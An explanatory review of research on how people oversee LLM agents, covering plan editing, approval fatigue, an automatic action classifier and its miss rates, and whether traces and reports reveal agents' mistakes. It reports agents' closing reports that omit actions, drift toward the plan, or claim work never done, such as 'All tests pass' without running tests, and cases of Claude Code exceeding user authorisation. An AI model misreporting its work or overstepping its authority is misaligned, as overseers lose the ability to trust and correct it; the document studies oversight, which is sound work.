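In one task from *Plan-Then-Execute*, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and exchange another 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, and users could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. The agent then turned each main step into a single action, such as a call to a bank's currency service with the amount filled in. Users could approve, correct or replace this action before it ran, and could have the agent redo the step afterwards.

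The agent's plan put both currency transactions into one main step. Each main step became only one action, so the agent would carry out one transaction and miss the other unless the user noticed and split the step.

A plan like this is a more faithful explanation than a comment written afterwards, because the agent acts on it. But the agent can still turn a correct step into a wrong action. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan ended with the wrong result. In 49% of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in another 49% it failed to produce a valid action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of an action. For example, "Pay the credit card bill" looks right even if the agent later enters the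 wrong amount.

### What changed when people took part

The experiment had 248 participants in four groups of about 60. Each group either edited the plan or accepted it as written, and either supervised each action or let the agent run by itself. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Experts gave three of the agent's plans the top mark of 5, and the other three had flaws.

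The table shows how often each task ended with the correct result:

| Task | Score of the agent's plan (1–5) | No involvement | Supervised actions only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
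| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who took part in both planning and execution did barely better on average than people who took part in neither. Editing significantly improved the currency plan, and no run of that task succeeded without it. But nearly nine in ten runs still failed when people could edit the plan, so most of them must have missed the flaw or not fixed it properly.

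Editing made plans significantly worse on the TV repair task and on all three tasks where the plan was already correct. The alarm plan's average score fell from 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and to 4.8 in the other, and the success rate fell significantly too.

Supervising the actions significantly improved the results only for the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, so most supervisors still let the wrong itinerary through.

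The averages also suggest that supervision partly made up for bad editing. Among people who had edited the plan, those who could also supervise the actions succeeded 9 percentage points more often, while supervision made almost no difference for people who had not edited it.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors corrected or replaced at least one action. But people can be active without checking the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with a coding agent, participants inspected code, ran tests and sent follow-up requests, often without testing the assumptions the code depended on. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the available tests had passed.

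In *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing plans significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the agent's actions increased effort. People were also significantly less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in.

### Trusting plans that look right

Neither kind of involvement significantly improved the calibration of people's trust. The four groups had agreement scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Someone who trusted every unedited plan would have scored 0.50, being right about only the three perfect plans out of six.

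The results for each task suggest that people weren't distinguishing good plans from bad ones, rather than distinguishing them but being too cautious or too trusting overall. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people trusted about 87% of the perfect plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. The flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, two of which involved money, so participants had good reason to read them carefully.

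People who could edit the alarm plan were significantly less well calibrated than people who couldn't. Their edits had damaged some of the plans, and they probably trusted their own versions as much as others trusted the original.

However, the score is flawed because the researchers asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. Plan quality and outcome often didn't match. In fully automatic runs, the agent got the right result 78% of the time with the flawed credit card plan, but only 6% of the time with the perfect plan for Japan. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would usually have been right about the outcomes, but would have scored zero on both.

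After each run, the researchers also asked people whether they trusted the execution to be correct, and compared their answers with the actual results. People who had taken no part were right 66% of the time, compared with 54% if they had trusted every run. They judged the execution somewhat better than the plan. Taking part did not improve this score either. Even after the run, about six in ten people who had taken no part trusted a wrong itinerary for Japan.

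### How much an old model can tell us

The success rates in this experiment are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to produce a valid action from a perfect plan, a mistake a current model would seldom make in tasks this simple. The currency error depended on a rule that each main step became one action. An agent that could take several actions per step might have completed both transactions from the same plan. Users also couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing transaction then couldn't add it.

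People's difficulty in finding errors in a fluent plan is more likely to persist with newer models, because these models write at least as fluently and their remaining errors may be harder to see.

Editing also helps less when the agent's plans are better. Suppose a user spoils 5% of the good plans she reads and repairs half of the bad ones. If 50 of 100 plans are good, she spoils 2.5 and repairs 25, for a net gain of 22.5 good plans. If 95 are good, she spoils 4.75 and repairs 2.5, for a net loss of 2.25. A newer agent might prevent some of this damage by questioning edits that make no sense, which the agent in the experiment could not do.

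### Changing part of a plan

Later tools, such as Cocoa and Magentic-UI, give users finer control by letting them add, edit and remove steps in a list. Magentic-UI also lets users share the work, guards certain actions and includes a final check.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested a tool that shows the plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Arrows show which results each subtask needs from earlier ones. The user can edit the boxes and arrows by hand or write feedback for the planner, a language model. If the feedback concerns the whole plan P, the planner rewrites all of it:

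P′ = planner(P, feedback)

The user can also select a part S and give feedback on that alone. The planner then rewrites S, and the program fits it back into the unchanged remainder:

P′ = planner(S, feedback) ⊕ (P \ S)

Thirteen people from an industry research lab used two versions of the tool to repair faulty plans. In the basic version, they could give feedback on the whole plan and make single edits by hand. The advanced version added feedback on selected parts and commands for merging or splitting steps, which the model could carry out.

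People reached the right answer in 71% of tasks with the basic version and 63% with the advanced one. The difference is only four tasks out of 52, too small to show that the extra features did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. People did find that editing the diagram took less effort with the extra features (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). As the sessions went on, they trusted the model's edits more and checked the results less, which He and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

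Correct feedback can still produce a bad plan. In a separate test without users, He and colleagues broke working plans in known ways and gave the planner accurate instructions for repairing them. On mathematical problems, rewriting the whole plan led to the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% when the planner rewrote only the selected part and 66% when it rewrote that part but was also given the rest of the plan.

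Adding a missing step was especially difficult, with success rates of 86% when the planner rewrote the whole plan and 13% when it rewrote only a part. For partial rewrites, the planner saw only the selected steps and their required inputs and outputs, so its changes often didn't work with the rest of the plan. Participants liked targeted changes because they left the other steps alone, and some compared feedback on the whole plan to rolling dice, but rewriting the whole plan worked better in this test.

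### Preventing mistakes or correcting them

Editing a plan is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits before handing over a task, watched the agent work and reviewed the result.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies in a study of 48 people using agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they appeared.

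These are separate ways to reduce harm:

P(uncorrected problem) = P(problem occurs) × P(person doesn't correct it | problem occurs)

If an agent causes a problem in 20% of tasks and people correct half of them, 10% of tasks end with an uncorrected problem. A strategy that halves the number of problems reduces this to 5%, even if people still correct only half. A plan-based strategy can therefore improve a team's work without teaching its members anything about when to distrust the agent.

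This result is more favourable to planning than the one in *Plan-Then-Execute*, but the two experiments measured different outcomes. An agent can avoid problematic actions and still fail to finish a task correctly. The agents, tasks and controls also differed.

In interviews, Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. A stop button doesn't help much if people can't tell the dangerous step from the others.

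### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are website designs meant to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that gives consent to share their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

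Participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause. They approved the agent's actions by letting the video continue and rejected them by skipping it. They couldn't take over the browser, so the experiment tested whether they would stop the agent but not whether they could correct it.

Tang and colleagues' table shows that people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising an agent than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although their text reports an improvement in 14. On average across the tasks, people avoided 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising.

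Much of that difference may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided the dark pattern by itself in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors could succeed in the 11 tasks by letting the video run. In the five where Operator stopped to ask, avoidance averaged 54% under supervision and 33% when people worked alone. This suggests that asking the user at the right moment can help, but there were only about 11 people per task in each condition.

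Some of the success also came from people abandoning tasks. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping avoided the dark pattern but left the task unfinished.

Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent selected. One said they "did not even see" the others, and another later realised they would have chosen a different product. People supervising an agent can therefore avoid more manipulation while understanding less about what is on the page.

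### When the person knows something the agent doesn't

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the task description contained everything the agent needed, so participants could help only by catching errors. In ordinary use, people often leave out details they consider obvious. For example, a nurse who asks an agent to "book the usual room for Thursday" may have to tell it which room she means.

User involvement has helped more when requests were incomplete. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification raised task success by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. That is the best case, but it is far larger than any average gain in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

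Tang and colleagues describe two other systems in which human involvement improved the work. Collaborative Gym is a framework for testing people and agents together on simulated and real tasks, and its results favoured collaboration. CowPilot, a web agent that asks for help when it gets stuck, performed better overall with that help. A person using CowPilot also knows from the agent's request where to look, whereas someone reading a whole plan has to find the weak point alone.

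### How often should the agent ask?

An agent that asks for confirmation only at the end may have built ten steps on an early mistake, but asking after every step wastes the person's time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to choose the checkpoints that minimise the total time. In its study of eight people, users repeatedly confirmed a step, diagnosed any error, corrected it and redid the work that depended on it.

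Suppose a task has ten steps of one minute each, each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes half a minute. After an error, the agent has to redo everything from the faulty step up to the checkpoint. If we ignore errors in the repeated work, the expected extra time is:

| When the person checks | Time spent checking | Time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 5.0 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
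| After steps 5 and 10 | 1.0 minute | 1.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| At the end | 0.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

Two user checks are best when an LLM agent plans and carries out a task. Changkun, a blogger who summarised the research, reports that intermediate confirmation reduced completion time by 13.5% and that 81% of participants preferred it. He recommends placing the checks just before actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

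The calculation assumes that a person who checks will find the error. If she often misses it, extra checks take just as much time but save less work. Checking only at the end doesn't solve this, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's actions.

### What an approval rate can show

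Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent was working. One request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that this turns users into "OK-button machines".

The best-known evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because it also depends on how many of the requests are safe:

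P(approve) = P(safe) · P(approve | safe) + P(unsafe) · P(approve | unsafe)

Users with the same approval rate can differ in how well they catch unsafe requests. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests. The first receives 70 unsafe ones, rejects them all and approves the other 930. The second receives ten unsafe ones and approves them all, but rejects 70 harmless requests that she misunderstood. Both have an approval rate of 93%.

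Newer figures have the same limitation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans. They may check plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. A rejection also doesn't show that the user found a mistake, because they may just want the work done another way.

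People may also choose sensibly where to focus. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several didn't always read the agent's reasoning because it took too long or there was too much of it.

Anthropic tested how often people carelessly approve requests they should reject. It replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue.

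This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, but it probably overstates the problem in real work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most prompts in its product with an automatic classifier.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Testers caught only six of those it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

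The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's comments because they might contain persuasive excuses for a bad action. In Anthropic's tests on the real cases, the classifier did worse when it also received those comments and the agent's tool outputs. Anthropic added both at once, so the test can't show how much of the decline came from the comments.

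## Can people find an agent's mistakes from its own account?

Anthropic's classifier evaluates an agent's actions without using its comments. When people come back to a finished task, they tend to read the agent's message about its work first, and often read nothing else.

Suppose a nurse asks an LLM agent to reorder the ward's gloves and dressings, then goes to see a patient. The software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, keeps a log of the agent's actions, such as opening the stock list, searching the supplier's catalogue and submitting an order. The trace, which the nurse can read afterwards, also includes the agent's comments, such as "Medium gloves are out of stock, so I'll choose large." The closing report is the agent's last message: "I've ordered this month's gloves and dressings." The report is true, but unless the nurse opens the trace and spots the comment, she won't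 know that the wrong gloves are coming.

### What the closing report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their logs. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A language model split each report into separate claims, such as "I updated the login page". Fixed rules matched claims that named a file or command to an action in the log, and a language model handled most of the others. The first measure is omission:

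omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of what the agents had done.

The high omission rate mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so even "I updated all twelve test files" would count as a reference to one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore has an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59 = 93%, however well the agent chose what to mention.

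Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report on its own and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list against the log using F1. The average was 0.20 out of 1, and they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the agent's actions. Length limits this score too. In a session with 59 actions, a list of four correct actions would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13.

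Users need a report to include the actions that would change what they do next, such as the switch to large gloves, but few want a list of 59 actions. The logs contained 1,148 hard-to-reverse commands, including deletions and forced overwrites of shared code, but the study doesn't report how often the agents mentioned them.

Omissions from the agent's report also barely predicted whether the developer would later change or remove some of its code. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened. The paper's abstract describes this as no difference, which is nearly right for practical purposes, but the gap was statistically significant.

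### Reports that resemble the plan

Coding agents often write a plan and then depart from it. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents left an average of 28% of their planned steps undone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether an agent's closing report describes what it did or what it planned.

They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action. For each pair they found the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two scores follow:

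divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits that file and then another, but never runs the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The agent then reports, "Edited the form and ran the tests." Both claims match the plan, but only the edit matches the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

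In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero and 39% of reports scored above zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work (the rank correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55).

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Repair can't then be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the highest possible score:

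repair ≤ (planned steps missing from the log) / (length of report)

In the example, one missing step and two claims allow a maximum of 0.5. Repair could therefore rise with divergence even if the plan didn't influence the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which hardly changed the result, but the adjustment doesn't remove the maximum. They could test how much of the drift is real by swapping reports between sessions and repeating the analysis.

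### Claims without a matching action

A missing detail is less worrying than a claim about something the agent never did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found some clear examples of such claims by hand. One report said "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review), but its log recorded only that it had inspected an earlier test run and read some files.

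This study does not establish how common such claims are. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim and classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then coded 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They classed only 36% of these claims as supported, compared with 67% for the model. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is far too low to rely on the model, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

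The hand-coded figure can't replace it, because the researchers chose the sample to include a mix of the model's verdicts, not to represent all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true. For example, "Added 62 new tests" could be right even if the log doesn't record the number. The model did better in the researchers' check of how it extracted plans (F1 of 0.81), so the failure affects the count of false claims much more than the comparison with the plan.

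Newer models don't necessarily give fuller accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Leaving out one such obstacle can matter more than leaving out 50 routine actions, because a user who doesn't know about the missing file will assume that the agent had everything it needed.

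A complete log would show whether an agent ran the tests, but not why it chose large gloves. The reason written in the trace may not be the actual reason for the choice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so some choices may have no written reason to check.

### Mistakes in a process that looks reasonable

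People sometimes miss a mistake even when it appears in the agent's trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues investigated this in three studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, one of which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The trace could also be wrong about the agent's own actions. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

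Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter formats in the second study. They made three kinds of summary by hand for tasks the agent had already finished: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification was a checklist of what a correct answer required and the assumptions the agent had made. For the nurse's order, it might include "Assumes that large gloves are acceptable."

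People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each format came with different tasks. People took longest with the specification, at 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for the other two, and some found it confusing to read requirements without an account of how the agent had worked. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

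For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages in the paper:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
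| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With the new interface, people correctly identified errors faster (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (g = 0.85).

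People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so over-reliance stayed at 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

With 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit. Few people would redo the task in everyday use.

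The specification may have raised confidence because it showed a green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers placed the ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The interface therefore made the agent's account easier to read but didn't independently check whether it was true.

### Code that passes its checks

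With a coding agent, people can inspect the work as well as the agent's description of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

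People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a club member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. But someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. The researchers used records of people's actions to see how far they got towards a revealing test of this kind:

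| What people did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects, one through general checking and one by reading the code. In about half of the failures, people had made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five cases people had the evidence on their screen but didn't realise what it meant.

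People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't show that spending longer leads to better checking. Their confidence was almost the same in both cases, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

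After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence did not predict any better whether they were right.

Seeing a visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (p = 0.046). But those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). A quick return to complacency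 is plausible, and several participants described something like it, but the evidence is weak.

### Diagnosing a known failure

Two other studies found that structured traces helped people a great deal. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that turns a coding agent's recorded actions into a branching diagram. Larger symbols mark actions that took longer, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions, each on a different trace, about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They saw five traces in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary text of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace runs on. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text.

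Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, went further and gave people a diagnosis. His system sorts a failed run into a category, such as misunderstanding the problem, then produces a flow diagram, a written explanation and suggested fixes. Twenty people, half of them in technical jobs, each studied three failures: one as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with the system's full output.

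| | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause identified, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause identified, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to fixes that people proposed after seeing the structured explanation. Technical participants' fixes averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 after the raw trace.

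These are large differences, but the structured explanation named a root cause, so people could do well by repeating it. The program behind it classified 26 of 32 failures correctly, and the study doesn't show what people did when the diagnosis was wrong. That matters because their confidence also rose, from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7 among technical participants. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Its table lists one planning failure among the 32, but its discussion says planning failures made up 43.8%.

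Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast with the earlier results. Joshi's participants knew that the agent had failed and only had to find out why. In the VibeTrace experiment, each question directed people to some part of the agent's work, and the display marked failed actions in red. The people checking aquarium prices or Python code first had to decide whether anything was wrong. An agent can estimate a ticket price or leave refunds out of a sum without any action failing, so VibeTrace would not have marked these mistakes.

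Two VibeTrace users found their agents' mistakes in different ways. One saw three red marks in a long run. The first was for a search tool that had reached its usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two appeared because the agent lacked the tool it needed to write files, so it never produced the web page he had asked for. The second user's agent built a meal-suggestion app without any failed action, but it chose a visual style he didn't like, which he discovered by looking at the app. The diagram then let him return to the step before the design work, tell the agent to ask about the style, and keep everything it had done up to that point.

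VibeTrace also turns such corrections into written instructions that the agent can reuse. On 20 software tasks, each run five times, the agent succeeded in 68% of runs with these instructions and 65% without them. An automatic checker supplied the feedback in this test, so the result doesn't show how much the agent would gain from feedback from people, who sometimes miss errors or correct things that were right.

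### How developers review agents' work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, held in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards and relied on several shortcuts.

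One way developers reviewed an agent's work was to treat its plan as a description of what it had done. A developer who did this said, "I don't care what it does in between." But in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents left out more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. Leaving out steps isn't always a fault, since developers were equally likely to change the code later whether or not the agent had kept to its plan, but it does mean that a plan to run the tests is poor evidence that the agent ran them.

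Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests. The supplied tests didn't cover the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, for example. A developer who reads "All tests pass" in a closing report without opening the test results is also relying on the agent's word.

Other developers skimmed the agent's summary and looked over the parts of the code that seemed important. One asked two different agents to do the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, which helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews didn't measure how many errors developers missed with each shortcut, and skimming may work less well for developers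 who now give agents longer tasks.

Developers also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know enough to check its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced people were not correspondingly less confident.

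## Why do explanations help in some settings and not in others?

People who know that an agent has failed can often use a clear trace to find out why. But people who had to decide whether Magentic-UI's answers were right accepted just as many wrong ones with a clearer interface. Researchers have proposed four accounts of this difference, which concern the effort of checking, whether the explanation makes checking possible, the persuasive effect of reasons, and whether the person knows anything that the agent doesn't. Most direct tests of these accounts use AI advice on single decisions, where it is easier to vary one factor at a time.

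### Is checking worth the effort?

On the cost account, people check an agent's work when they expect the check to save more than it costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the nurse's LLM agent has made a mistake in an order. Reading the trace gives her a 50% chance of catching it, and a mistake she misses will cost her 60 minutes. Checking is then worth

0.10 × 0.50 × 60 = 3 minutes

An explanation can help by making the check shorter or more likely to succeed. If the trace takes two minutes to read, the user will read it, but if it takes six, she will sensibly skip it. Raising her chance of catching the mistake to 90% would make checking worth 5.4 minutes of her time, so the six-minute trace still wouldn't be worth reading.

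People also have less reason to check a better agent. If the chance of a mistake falls to 2%, checking saves only 36 seconds on average, so the nurse skips even the two-minute trace and accepts the few mistakes that remain. Researchers would count this as over-reliance, although it saves her time overall. But she will also skip checks that are worth making if she thinks the chance is 2% when it is really 10%, or if a mistake would take the 60 minutes from someone else.

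Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this account with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

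The first of five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had 340 participants and used mazes with sides of 10, 25 or 50 squares. In the small and medium mazes, the explanation, a highlighted path, made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected an improvement in the medium mazes too, so the task had to be harder than they predicted before the explanation helped.

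The format also mattered. Writing the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation, even though the list described the same route as the highlighting. In a small exploratory test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

Another 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

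The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, because it changed only the reward. But effort alone isn't enough to catch every error. Many of the people who checked Magentic-UI's answers redid the task themselves, and the group still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Can the person check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, finding a path through a large maze takes a long search, but following a highlighted path is quick. The paper compares this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

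Some explanations let people check that a solution works but not that none exists. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another might still lead to the same exit. Similarly, a nurse can follow a planner's proposed plan step by step to see whether it works, but when the planner reports that her goals conflict, she usually has to trust its proof that no plan can meet them all.

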